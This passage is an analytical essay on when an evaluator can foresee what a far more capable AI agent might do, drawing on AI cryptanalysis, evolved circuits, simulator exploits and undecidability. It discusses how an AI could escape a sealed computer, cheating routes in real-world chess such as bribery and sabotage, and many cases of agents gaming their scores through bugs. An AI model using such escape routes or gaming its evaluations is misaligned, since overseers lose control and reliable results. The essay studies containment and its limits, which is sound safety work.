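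A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), stresses that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and that the model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone else had. The post also suggests that more such results are likelier against public-key schemes, the family that includes HAWK, than against symmetric ciphers, in which both parties share a key. Public-key schemes need a mathematical object that is easy to calculate with in one direction and hard to reverse without the secret. Few objects have this property, they are all highly structured, and too few people have studied them for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Symmetric ciphers are messy by design, which leaves little structure to exploit.

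Anthropic's second result fits this contrast. AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, has been public since 2001. Mythos improved an attack on a weakened version that has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but both are "meet-in-the-middle" attacks, which save time by storing intermediate results in a huge table. The new attack is therefore closer to an unforeseen move than to an unlisted strategy. It is also far from practical, since the attacker would first need 2^105 chosen messages encrypted with the secret key.

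HAWK and AES both have complete, public rules, so completeness can't explain why one result was much more damaging than the other. The amount of unexplored structure explains the difference better, as it did for Nim and the random password.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The rules for multiplying matrices are even more familiar than those of HAWK. An n-by-n matrix is a square table of numbers, and each entry in the product of two such matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. The obvious method takes about n^3 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Cutting larger matrices into four blocks and applying his method repeatedly reduces the total to about n^2.81.

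The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that algorithms for multiplying n × n matrices can get arbitrarily close to. It is at least 2 because any method has to produce all n^2 entries of the answer. By 2024, researchers had lowered the upper bound to about 2.371. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes an exponent of 2 as the goal mathematicians hoped to reach, and many of them expected it to be the true value.

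*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes two AI-generated proofs from OpenAI that together put the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, at 9/4. The first, released on 2 October, showed that ω is at most 9/4, and other mathematicians have since proved this independently. The second, released on 24 November, gives the matching lower bound. OpenAI also formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, a proof-checking language.

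The October proof, like the argument about Hex, showed that something suitable must exist, but it did not supply an algorithm. Within four weeks, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave explicit algorithms.

Pass's construction begins with a trick that uses only school algebra. Suppose someone wants to multiply one polynomial, A, by each of c + 1 others, P₁ to P₍c+1₎, using only c multiplications. They form the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, and multiply each by A. Then they multiply the second result by z, the third by z^2 and so on, and add everything together. The terms in the middle cancel, leaving

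AP₁ − z^c AP₍c+1₎.

If c is large enough, the two remaining products involve separate ranges of powers of z, so AP₁ is visible. The other products then follow one by one from the differences.

This saves a multiplication but makes each input slightly longer, which cancels the benefit. The gain comes from the empty gap between the two remaining products. With a small change to the inputs, part of one further product fits into that gap, so c multiplications now give c + 2 results.

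By repeating the trick in many variables, Pass obtains every exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

When c is large, each logarithm is close to the small fraction added to 1 inside it, so the ratio approaches 3/2 and the whole expression approaches 9/4.

A mathematician in 1969 could have followed this trick line by line. It was still an unlisted strategy because nobody had deduced it from the rules of arithmetic. Unlike the air conditioner, it required no new facts about the world.

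Between the two OpenAI proofs, other mathematicians showed that 9/4 was the best exponent this kind of argument could give. As Maier points out, that result limited only one method, and a different method might still have done better. The November proof ruled this out. It shows that any algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 could be used to compress certain computational networks repeatedly until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such algorithm can exist. This is an outcome bound, and it applies to every agent that multiplies matrices by doing arithmetic on their entries.

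The bound does not identify the algorithms that reach an exponent of 9/4 or come close to it, and it is weak for matrices of ordinary size. For any n of at least 2, the November paper gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is about 3 million when n is 1,024. Strassen's method takes 7^10, or about 282 million, at that size, and there could be many unlisted algorithms in between. An older bound by Markus Bläser, roughly 2.5n^2, is stronger for matrices smaller than about 625 by 625. Pass describes his own algorithm as "galactic", meaning that its hidden constants are too large for anyone to use it.

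Experts who knew all the rules had missed algorithms with exponents far below 2.371. Many of them had also expected, without proof, an exponent of 2, which the November result rules out for every agent. An evaluator who had assumed that a superintelligence would eventually multiply matrices in about n^2 steps would therefore have overestimated its abilities.

### How complete is physics?

People set the rules of a formal game, so they can know that the list is complete. Physicists have to infer the laws of nature from observations, and a theory can agree with every observation so far and still leave something out.

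Newton's mechanics agreed with the available evidence for about two centuries. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, remarks that nobody would blame Newton for not considering that velocities near the speed of light don't simply add up. If two carriages approach each other at 30 metres per second each, Newton's theory gives a relative speed of 60 metres per second. Einstein's formula, (u + v)/(1 + uv/c^2), where u and v are the two speeds and c is the speed of light, gives an answer that differs by about one part in 10^14. No instrument of Newton's time could have detected the difference, so checking the theory more carefully against the available evidence would only have increased people's confidence in it.

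Arbital gives arguments on both sides of whether a far more capable agent could use physical laws that we don't know. The main argument that it could is historical. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen the technology of the twentieth, even though they had the same kind of brain. Every earlier generation was unaware of important laws of nature, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first to know them all.

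On the other hand, chemists have measured the rules of chemistry very accurately and can explain them by the behaviour of the underlying particles. A new theory would have to agree with those measurements, just as Einstein's agrees with Newton's at everyday speeds. New physics therefore doesn't usually make possible what the old rules excluded under the conditions where people tested them.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The historical one is strong against anyone who says we know all the laws, but much weaker against a specific exclusion, such as the one about lead and gold. It is still a reason to require good justification for an exclusion. About a thousand years ago, the Persian philosopher Avicenna denied that alchemists could truly turn one metal into another. He was right about chemical methods, but because he knew nothing of protons, his claim was a correct forecast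 rather than an outcome bound.

The Fermi paradox is some evidence against faster-than-light travel. The universe is old and contains a vast number of stars, yet we see no sign of other civilisations. If physics allowed travel faster than light, civilisations from a much larger region could have reached us by now, which would make their absence even harder to explain. Arbital calls this evidence weak, and it would disappear if there were no other civilisations. It also bears only on powers whose use we would notice from Earth. We would not notice, for example, an unknown effect that helped a program send a signal out of a sealed computer.

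Arbital asks whether anyone can rule out unknown physics as a way for an AI to escape from a sealed computer. It also asks whether, under the best conditions, we could reasonably be closer to 20 or 80 per cent confident that we had contained one. That is a very wide range for a system whose software its builders may know line by line. Known physics also leaves room for doubt, since evolved circuits have exploited familiar physical effects that their designers had not taken into account.

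### Small worlds

Decision theorists faced the same problem when they asked where their methods apply. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) is the basis of modern Bayesian decision theory, in which a person assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and chooses the action with the best expected result. Savage thought this made sense only in what he called a small world. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, defines a small world as one where a person can always consider the consequences of an action before taking it. In a large world, some problems can only be dealt with when they arise.

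Binmore says that a game counts as a small world "almost by definition", because its rules specify everything that can happen. But *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (Savage, 2020), by Savage's son Sam, quotes his father as saying that it is beyond our power "to plan a picnic or to play a game of chess" on this principle. The two statements rely on different senses of knowing the rules. Chess is a small world if a complete description of the game is enough, but a large one if the player must also have worked out what follows from that description.

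Leonard Savage's theory requires the more demanding sense. As Binmore explains, the decision-maker has to consider in advance every piece of information they might receive, and revise their opinions until those opinions are consistent. Binmore's clearest example of a large world is scientific research. Unlike chess players, who know what counts as a position, researchers can't even guess which possibilities their successors will take seriously.

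The provable optimum that a small world can offer is only as good as its description. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives the example of a manufacturer who wants to package soup in as little tin as possible. For a cylinder of fixed volume V and radius r, the surface area is 2πr^2 + 2V/r. This is smallest when the height equals the diameter, and no cylinder can beat it. But a sphere holding the same amount of soup has about 13 per cent less surface. A manufacturer who took "can" to mean "cylinder" would have a valid proof and would still lose to a competitor who was willing to sell soup in balls. (The competitor would then have to stop the balls rolling off the shelves.)

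### Wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called many social policy problems "wicked". One property of wicked problems, they wrote, is that they have no enumerable set of possible solutions and no well-described set of permitted operations. They contrasted these problems with chess and mathematics, where the permitted operations are explicit, and to a lesser extent with chemistry. Nobody has written down all the legitimate responses to street crime, for example, which might include disarming the police or repealing some of the laws that define the crimes.

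Rittel and Webber treat the missing list of solutions and the missing list of operations as one property, but the cases from 2026 show that a problem can lack one list and have the other. Matrix multiplication has a short, explicit list of operations, yet nobody had enumerated the good algorithms. Street crime differs in having no agreed operations. A mathematician can check a proposed algorithm against the rules of arithmetic, but there is no such check for a proposal to repeal a law, and people may disagree about whether repeal solves the problem or redefines it.

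This also makes useful bounds much harder to find. The domino proof works because nobody may cut a domino, and the lower bound on matrix multiplication works because an algorithm may use only arithmetic. A planner has few such fixed rules to reason from. The number of burglaries can't fall below zero, but this bound on the outcome doesn't help anyone foresee how a more capable planner would reach zero.

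## Whether actions reach causes the model leaves out

Perhaps a domain is rich when an agent's actions can reach omitted causes, which are physical, computational or human influences on the outcome that the evaluator's model does not represent. Even an engineer with a complete circuit diagram can be surprised by how a circuit behaves, because a real circuit also responds to heat, stray radio waves and whatever shares its power supply. The standard example is an attempt to design an oscillator automatically, which also produced some radio receivers.

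### The evolved radio

An oscillator is a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a resistor and a capacitor, but low frequencies need large capacitors, which are hard to build into a chip. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to make an oscillator without capacitors.

Layzell used ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any combination. An evolutionary algorithm chose the switch settings. Such an algorithm starts with random designs, scores them, and makes the next generation from altered and recombined copies of the better ones. Layzell's tested every design on the board itself, not in a simulation. A computer took 20 readings of the output, 100 microseconds apart, and calculated a score that took no account of how the circuit worked.

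The target frequency was 25 kHz, or 25,000 cycles per second. If the average frequency f was above 60 Hz, the score was

a + k × (L/H) × (T − |T − f|),

and otherwise it was just a. Here a is the average strength of the output, L and H are the lowest and highest of the frequency readings, T is the target and k is a scaling constant. The last bracket is largest when f equals T. The ratio L/H rewards a steady signal, so a circuit whose readings averaged 25 kHz but ranged from 20 to 30 kHz would get only two-thirds of the points for frequency.

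The term a rewarded any output, even noise. Layzell included it to give the early generations something to build on, because a network of transistors oscillates only under precise conditions that almost never arise by chance, as he confirmed in preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation. However, it also let a circuit earn points by amplifying a signal from somewhere else. Layzell had guarded against one such signal, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, with the 60 Hz threshold, but the laboratory's computers were also giving off radio waves.

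Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within one per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. The signals only had to look stable for the two milliseconds of sampling, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz.

A radio receiver needs an aerial and a very high input impedance, so that it draws almost no current from the faint signal it picks up. The printed tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and the open programmable switch they led to provided an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. Many circuits that failed to oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near them. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Layzell compared his reaction to the smile one gives a child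 who solves a common problem in an original way.

The radio depended on a cause the model left out, because the plan for an oscillator included transistors and switches but not the computers across the room. This example falls well short of strong uncontainability, since the experimenters understood the radio once they had found it.

### Other circuits that depended on their surroundings

The successful oscillators were hard to explain too. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30 per cent. The experimenters built a simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, but the simulated circuits didn't oscillate. The programmable switches almost certainly contributed to the oscillation, but nobody could probe the circuitry inside them.

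In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in. The oscilloscope gave current a path to ground through its resistance of 10 million ohms. Layzell simulated one of these circuits with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, and the simulated circuit worked, so in this case he had found the cause that the model had left out.

Another group of oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after the computer reset the switches, whether the iron was on or off, but failed if the computer set the same switches in a different order. They probably depended on electric charge left by the original order, which the small jolt from the mains disturbed when the iron was unplugged. The soldering iron could therefore affect the circuits, but there is no sign that it helped them work.

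Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) had reported similar effects in a different device. Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure 100 cells in the corner of a reprogrammable chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any outside components. Many people thought this was impossible, because a signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the cycles the circuit had to tell apart. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the circuit did it perfectly.

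Thompson tested which cells mattered by holding as many as possible at a constant output without harming performance. That left 32 cells. Some had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of these constant severely damaged performance. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The measuring equipment was another cause a model could leave out. It responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a useless circuit that copied its input to its output could earn a few points, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson had to correct the scoring formula by about 0.7 per cent to stop this.

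Thompson reported that his circuit worked perfectly over the whole 10°C range in which it had evolved. When he moved it to another part of the chip, its score fell by about seven per cent, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Later accounts tend to make the circuit sound more fragile than this. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

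A search can fail even when the material has plenty of physics to exploit. *Evolution in Materio* describes a similar task, with tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz, in which some attempts produced a working discriminator and others failed.

### Can a simulation have omitted causes?

Bird and Layzell argue that a device can develop a new kind of sensor, as the radio did, under three conditions. It must be in a real physical environment, its components must not be confined to roles assigned by the experimenter, and the components must be sensitive to many kinds of stimulus. The second condition is the least obvious. Engineers design digital chips so that each group of transistors is either fully on or fully off, which lets them ignore everything in between, but Thompson's algorithm had no such restriction.

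The only earlier device they knew of that met all three conditions was Gordon Pask's, which he demonstrated in 1958. It was a dish of ferrous sulphate solution in which threads of iron grew between electrodes. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current, which let more threads grow. In about half a day the dish could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. The threads were also sensitive to temperature, vibration, chemicals and magnetism, and Pask grew another structure that detected magnetic fields.

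Bird and Layzell conclude that simulating this process is practically impossible. A programmer has to specify how each stimulus affects each sensor, and can include only the parts of the environment that seem relevant, because otherwise the simulation would be too slow. The possible interactions are therefore fixed in advance.

Taylor (2021), in *Evolutionary Innovation Viewed as Novel Physical Phenomena and Hierarchical Systems Building*, gives a related reason. Simulated objects usually interact in only one way, whereas physical objects have mechanical, electrical and chemical properties, so a part that is useful for one property can turn out to be useful for another. This limit is common in simulations but not necessary. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) gives the example of a virtual component that moves a limb and also responds to light, so that it could later evolve into a simple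 eye. Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, proposed making virtual organisms out of the same simple dynamical system as their surroundings, so that they could exploit almost any process that system supports.

A more serious problem for the claim is that programmers don't know everything their code allows. Lehman and colleagues collected many cases in which evolution exploited mistakes in a simulator. Karl Sims, for example, evolved virtual creatures that swam at unrealistic speeds by twitching small parts of their bodies. The twitching exploited errors from the simulator's Euler method, which calculates motion in short steps and treats speed and force as constant during each step.

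A weight on a spring shows why this creates energy. If the weight swings with angular frequency ω and each step lasts Δt, the Euler method multiplies its energy by 1 + ω²Δt² at every step, although the energy should stay constant. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the weight gains about 1 per cent in a second if ω = 1, and about 170 per cent if ω = 10. Faster motion therefore adds much more energy, which a creature can use to swim by twitching quickly.

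Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft virtual robots in a simulator that saved time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and they sank into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing them upward, and the repeated pushes made them drift quickly across the floor. In Robert Feldt's simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier, a huge braking force could exceed the largest number the computer could store and roll over to zero. Evolution soon produced controllers that braked with enormous force and received perfect scores for gentle braking.

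More recent learning methods have produced similar results. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them over the hiders' walls, because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was off the ground. The hiders pushed ramps through the outer wall at just the right angle, so that the seekers couldn't use them.

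In another case, the simulator was a neural network that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber had trained to imitate the video game *Doom*. An agent that practised inside it learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. Moving that way doesn't stop them in the real game.

Bird and Layzell are right that the code determines what can happen in a simulation, but this makes the simulation narrow only for someone who knows what the code implies. The physics an experimenter intends to simulate is a separate model from the physics the code produces, and a bug is a cause that the intended model leaves out.

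A program can also affect the computer it runs on. In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One evolved program won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The game's rules didn't cover memory. This is a modest precedent for Yudkowsky's story of tic-tac-toe in the real world, although it didn't involve bribery.

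Many of the surprises in these collections don't depend on causes the model leaves out. When Sims first tried to evolve walking, he got tall, stiff creatures that fell over, because falling gave them a high average speed. He had deliberately included gravity in the model, so falling was an unlisted strategy that relied only on modeled causes. Such cases are therefore not evidence for this criterion.

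### Control and feedback

An agent needs more than an omitted cause that affects the outcome. Let a stand for a plan, u for the omitted cause as it really is, and u₀ for whatever the model assumes in its place, which is often nothing. If Y is the outcome, the omitted cause contributes

D(a) = Y(a, u) − Y(a, u₀).

The criterion then has three parts. First, D must depend on which plan the agent chooses, because a disturbance that shifts every result by the same amount gives the agent no reason to prefer one plan over another. Second, the agent must be able to control the change in D reliably. Third, it must get feedback on that change that helps it tell useful plans from useless ones.

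The evolved radio satisfied all three. The algorithm could not control the computers in the laboratory, but it could control how strongly a circuit picked up their signals. Its only feedback was the score, and it needed no concept of radio waves. An evolutionary algorithm has to get its feedback by trial and error, but a more knowledgeable agent could rely on what it had learned elsewhere, as a person does when offering a bribe for the first time.

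Empowerment, a measure used in research on artificial agents, combines control with feedback. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can transmit to its own later sensor readings. This is the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing actions, where A is the action, S is the later reading and I is the information they share. An agent that can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable readings has log₂ N bits of empowerment, so eight readings give three bits.

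*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that influence counts towards empowerment only if the agent can observe it. Suppose an agent can turn a distant lamp on or off and has a sensor that reports on it. If the sensor is always right, the agent has one bit of empowerment. If the sensor is wrong 11 per cent of the time, the agent has about half a bit, and if it is wrong half the time, the agent has none, however well it controls the lamp.

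Empowerment counts all the agent's options, including those that don't help it reach its goal, so it isn't quite what an evaluator needs. It also matters whose knowledge goes into the calculation. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes between the control an environment makes possible in principle, the control an agent believes it has, and what the agent can actually do. The criterion concerns the last of these, which may increase as the agent explores.

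### The pebble and the Moon

Arbital's draft notes for *Rich domain* mention the evolved radio and add that gravity makes everything interact with everything. If any interaction were enough to make a domain rich, all physical domains would be rich. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a pebble thrown on Earth, which pulls on the Moon, but he thinks an AI couldn't isolate any effect it could control.

A calculation supports his claim. A 100-gram pebble accelerates the Moon by about 4.5 × 10^-29 metres per second squared. If nothing else acted on the Moon, this would move it about 2 × 10^-14 metres in a year, roughly the width of an atomic nucleus. Throwing the pebble ten metres changes the pull by about one part in 20 million. Every passing car has a larger effect, and no instrument could detect the difference. The thrower therefore has some influence on the Moon but no control over it and no feedback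 from it.

Small effects can grow over time in a chaotic system, so the throw might eventually make a visible difference to the Moon's position. This wouldn't help the thrower, because the effects of all the cars and other pebbles would grow too, and the thrower would have to know about every one of them to choose the right throw.

### Real-world chess

Arbital claims that almost all real-world problems are in rich domains, or could be for all we know, because most real things are entangled with many others. Its example is a real game of chess, which a player could try to win by choosing moves that exploit the opponent's psychology, annoy the opponent or cause a lapse of memory. The player could also bribe the opponent with candy or future wins, drug or shoot the opponent, move pieces when nobody is looking, pay the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated.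 The list also includes turning badly designed circuits into a radio to reach the Internet, and achieving whatever winning was supposed to achieve in some entirely different way.

Most of these, like the bribe in Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe story, depend on familiar causes and meet the control and feedback conditions quite easily. A player can see whether an opponent is annoyed, and people have long experience of what bribes can do. The radio plan is more speculative. Layzell's circuits received a signal and amplified it, whereas joining a network would mean transmitting signals in the right format and understanding the replies. His experiment shows that circuits can pick up radio waves nobody planned for, but that is only a small part of what the plan requires.

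The list explains why formal chess and real chess should be classified differently. Only real chess has causes that the model leaves out and that a player can affect and observe.

Since "almost all" is vague, Arbital also gives an operational version of the claim. On this version, if a superintelligence has more complicated options than a system confined to questions about what is provable from the standard axioms of set theory, we should assign at least a one-in-three probability to its being cognitively uncontainable.

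This is much weaker than "almost all", because it would be true even if two-thirds of such systems were containable. It also describes how confident people ought to be rather than how often they have been wrong, and Arbital doesn't derive the figure from any data. One in three seems reasonable as a warning against assuming that a domain is narrow, since few people would accept that risk of a bridge collapsing.

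The argument from entanglement also has a gap. It shows that actions have many effects outside the model, but these effects can be useless, as the pebble example shows. For almost all domains to be rich, at least one such effect must be controllable and observable in almost every domain. This is plausible where people or computers are involved, but it needs separate support for a falling rock or a sealed jar.

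### Does the criterion make every physical domain rich?

The control and feedback conditions are meant to let this criterion distinguish one real domain from another, even though no physical model is complete. They exclude the pebble, and they allow for degrees, since an agent may have a lot of control over one omitted cause and hardly any over another.

Ordinary digital design restricts transistors to being on or off and often uses a clock to make the parts wait for one another. Small electrical differences then rarely affect the result, so an agent has less to exploit than in a domain without these restrictions. Thompson considers such restrictions a real drawback, as do Bird and Layzell, because they rule out efficient and unusual circuits along with unwanted ones.

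However, control depends on the agent as well as the domain. Dharna and colleagues describe a task in the dungeon game *NetHack* in which an agent had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. One agent stayed on the first level and ate a hallucinogenic yellow mould, which made nearby monsters take on random appearances. When one looked like the Oracle, the software recorded a success. The agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time. Earlier, weaker agents had never found this method, so the task had seemed free of such shortcuts.

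The reply is therefore strongest when physics limits the effect, as with the pebble. It is weaker when it rests only on reports that no agent has used an omitted cause so far. Many ordinary settings may be rich for a superintelligence, and the criterion would then distinguish between them less well than it distinguishes Layzell's board from a digital chip.

### How can anyone inspect causes they haven't modelled?

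The evaluator is supposed to apply the criterion before the agent acts, but an omitted cause is by definition missing from the evaluator's model. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, similarly argues that the new possibilities in evolution were always there in physics and chemistry, and that a novelty of this kind shows that the observer's model was deficient. On this view, people seem able to recognise an omitted cause only in hindsight.

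An evaluator can often tell, though, that a model is missing something without knowing what it is. Bird and Layzell's three conditions are a start, because an engineer can check before any search begins whether parts are free to take on new roles and respond to many stimuli. An evaluator who had checked Layzell's board this way might not have thought of radio, but would have had good reason to expect something like it.

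Experimenters can also check for missing causes by changing things that shouldn't matter. According to the circuit diagram, swapping one transistor for an identical one should have no effect, and neither should unplugging an oscilloscope. If the result changes anyway, the model is incomplete. A simulation that fails to reproduce a working circuit also suggests that something is missing. Jason Lohn, who led research on evolvable systems at NASA's Ames Research Center, told Salon about experiments in which someone had accidentally powered a circuit through a faulty wire. Repairing the wire often ruined many of the most promising designs because they had come to depend on the fault.

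Another method is to let weaker agents search the domain first. Feldt's aircraft controllers exposed an error in his simulator, and he later developed evolution as a way to test software. But the method is far from complete. In the hide-and-seek experiments, the hiders at first ran away forever across an unbounded playground. The researchers added walls and a penalty for leaving, and the agents then exploited the simulator's physics.

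Each of these tests covers only what someone thinks to vary or some agent happens to try. Few people would have thought of unplugging the soldering iron on the next bench. Lehman and colleagues report that an evolutionary algorithm playing the Atari game *Q\*bert* found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and raised the best score by an algorithm from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had played the game for decades by then, and even its original developers hadn't known about the bug.

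## Whether strategies can be combined without limit

The sequence that exposed the *Q\*bert* bug consisted of ordinary jumps in a new order. This suggests another criterion, that a domain is rich if an agent can combine its actions into new strategies without limit. An evaluator could then know every action and still not know which strategies the agent could build from them.

### Three grades of composition

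In bounded composition, the agent has a fixed set of actions and can take only a limited number of steps. With k actions and at most n steps, there are k + k^2 + … + k^n possible sequences. For example, ten actions and at most six steps give 1,111,110 sequences.

In unbounded composition, the set of actions is still fixed, but a sequence can be as long as the agent likes. There are therefore infinitely many possible sequences, each of finite length. For example, a writer with only 26 letters and a space bar can write a text of any length.

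In tool-making composition, a strategy can produce something that makes a new action possible, as when someone builds a ladder and can then climb walls. If the agent already has one such tool, adding it to the ten actions raises the number of sequences of six steps or fewer to 1,948,716, an increase of about 75 per cent. If the agent must spend three of the six steps making the tool, only 1,463 sequences are possible in the three that remain. A tool is worth more to an agent that has time to keep using it, especially if it helps to make other tools.

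*The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) gives a related definition of open-endedness that, like richness, depends on an observer. If P_t is the set of possibilities for that observer at time t, a process is open-ended when P_{t+1} contains something that P_t did not. This is easy to satisfy because one new possibility is enough, even if it was there all along and the observer has only just noticed it.

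How much a tool adds also depends on how the evaluator lists actions. A keyboard shortcut for ten keystrokes saves time, but it doesn't let anyone type anything they couldn't type before. Even the ladder adds something only if the evaluator lists actions like "walk" and "jump". It adds nothing to a list of every movement a person's hands and feet can make, because building and climbing a ladder is a sequence of those movements.

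### Sequences and useful routes

The number of sequences can be far larger than the number of outcomes they produce. Suppose each of ten switches controls its own lamp, and all the lamps start off. There are 1,111,110 sequences of one to six flips, but they produce only 848 patterns of light, because the order doesn't matter and flipping a switch twice undoes it. Longer sequences can raise the total to at most 2^10 = 1,024 patterns.

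The number of useful routes also depends on the goal. None of the million or so sequences turns on all ten lamps, because that takes ten flips. With exactly ten flips there are 3,628,800 ways to do it, but they differ only in the order of the switches, so they would not normally count as different strategies.

In chess the sequences don't simplify as neatly, but most are still irrelevant. *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking*, a forum essay, estimates that about 10^40 games contain no obvious blunders, a tiny fraction of the total but still far too many to list.

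### A computer made of playing cards

Some domains let people combine simple parts into any computation. A Turing machine is the usual way to make this exact. It is an idealised computer with a tape divided into cells, each containing one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a table of rules determines its next step. For example, if it reads symbol 1 in state A, it might write symbol 18, move one cell left and stay in state A. Some combinations of state and symbol make it halt.

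A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape contains a suitable description of that machine. A system is Turing complete if someone can set it up to work as a universal machine, which means it can carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory.

Magic: The Gathering is a card game in which two players build decks from more than 20,000 different cards and fight with creatures and spells. *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) describes how to arrange a game so that it works as a universal Turing machine with two states and 18 symbols.

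Creatures serve as the tape. Each creature's type represents a symbol. For example, an Aetherborn is symbol 1 and a Sliver is symbol 18. The game has no neighbouring cells, so a creature's toughness (the damage needed to kill it) represents its distance from the head. The creature under the head has a toughness of 2, the ones on either side have 3, and so on. Green creatures are to the left of the head and white creatures are to the right.

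To read a cell, a player casts a spell that lowers every creature's toughness by 2 for the turn, which kills only the creature under the head. Other cards create a new creature whenever one of a particular type dies, and these cards serve as the table of rules. Players can set the rules they need because the game also has cards that change the wording of other cards. For example, the rule for writing symbol 18 and moving left is a card that originally created a black Zombie when a Cleric died, changed so that it creates a white Sliver when an Aetherborn dies.

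The head moves when one spell adds 2 to the toughness of every white creature and another subtracts 1 from the toughness of every creature. This puts the white creatures one step further from the head and the green ones one step closer.

A player can set up the machine with a 60-card tournament deck if they draw the right cards. Once it is running, neither player has any choices left. The player casting the spells wins if the machine halts. Otherwise the game goes on forever, which the official rules count as a draw.

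### What undecidability implies

No procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Suppose such a procedure, H, existed. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. If it would, D runs forever, and if it wouldn't, D halts. When D is given its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it doesn't halt, so H can't exist.

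Since the player in the Magic game wins exactly when the machine halts, no general procedure can determine who will win, even though no one has any choices left to make. Churchill and colleagues point out that it is also undecidable whether two strategies for playing Magic are equivalent. An evaluator can therefore have no general test for whether an apparently new strategy is equivalent to one already on the list.

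The same limit applies to a superintelligence, if it is a computer. It could settle many cases that people can't, but it couldn't have a method that settles every case.

Particular questions may still be easy. If a machine halts after ten steps, a player can follow it and see who wins. The same method works for any question about a fixed number of turns, such as whether the player will win within a million turns, provided that someone can always calculate the next position. Churchill and colleagues believe this is possible, but they leave it as a conjecture because they see no way to prove it without analysing more than 20,000 cards.

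Undecidability doesn't remove the limit on outcomes either. A game of Magic can end only in a win, a loss or a draw, however strange the computation within it. A domain's strategies can also be hard to list without the domain being undecidable, as in formal chess, which has a finite number of positions.

No physical domain is Turing complete in the strict sense, because real machines have limited memory and real card games have limited table space. A machine with a fixed amount of memory must eventually halt or repeat an earlier state, and waiting would in principle show which. But even 400 bits of memory have about 10^120 possible states, so the wait could be far longer than the age of the universe. In practice, "without limit" has to mean that any limit is too large to help the evaluator.

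### Who does the combining?

In the Magic machine, the rules of the game combine the steps and the players only carry them out. This isn't yet evidence that a more capable player could do anything surprising, since that would require the player to be able to choose among the combinations.

Conway's Game of Life has only a few rules, but its patterns can be combined into complex machines. It is played on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and can carry signals, and people have used their collisions to build logic gates and a complete Turing machine. Even the behaviour of small patterns can be hard to foresee. One pattern of five cells, which Wikipedia's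 *Conway's Game of Life* lists among John Conway's early discoveries, takes 1,103 steps to settle down.

The Game of Life has no players, so someone who only watches it has no strategies, however rich its behaviour. If they can set every cell at the start, they can draw whatever they like. The interesting case is in between, where an agent controls only a small region of a huge random grid and wants to turn the whole grid into, say, a picture of a smiling face.

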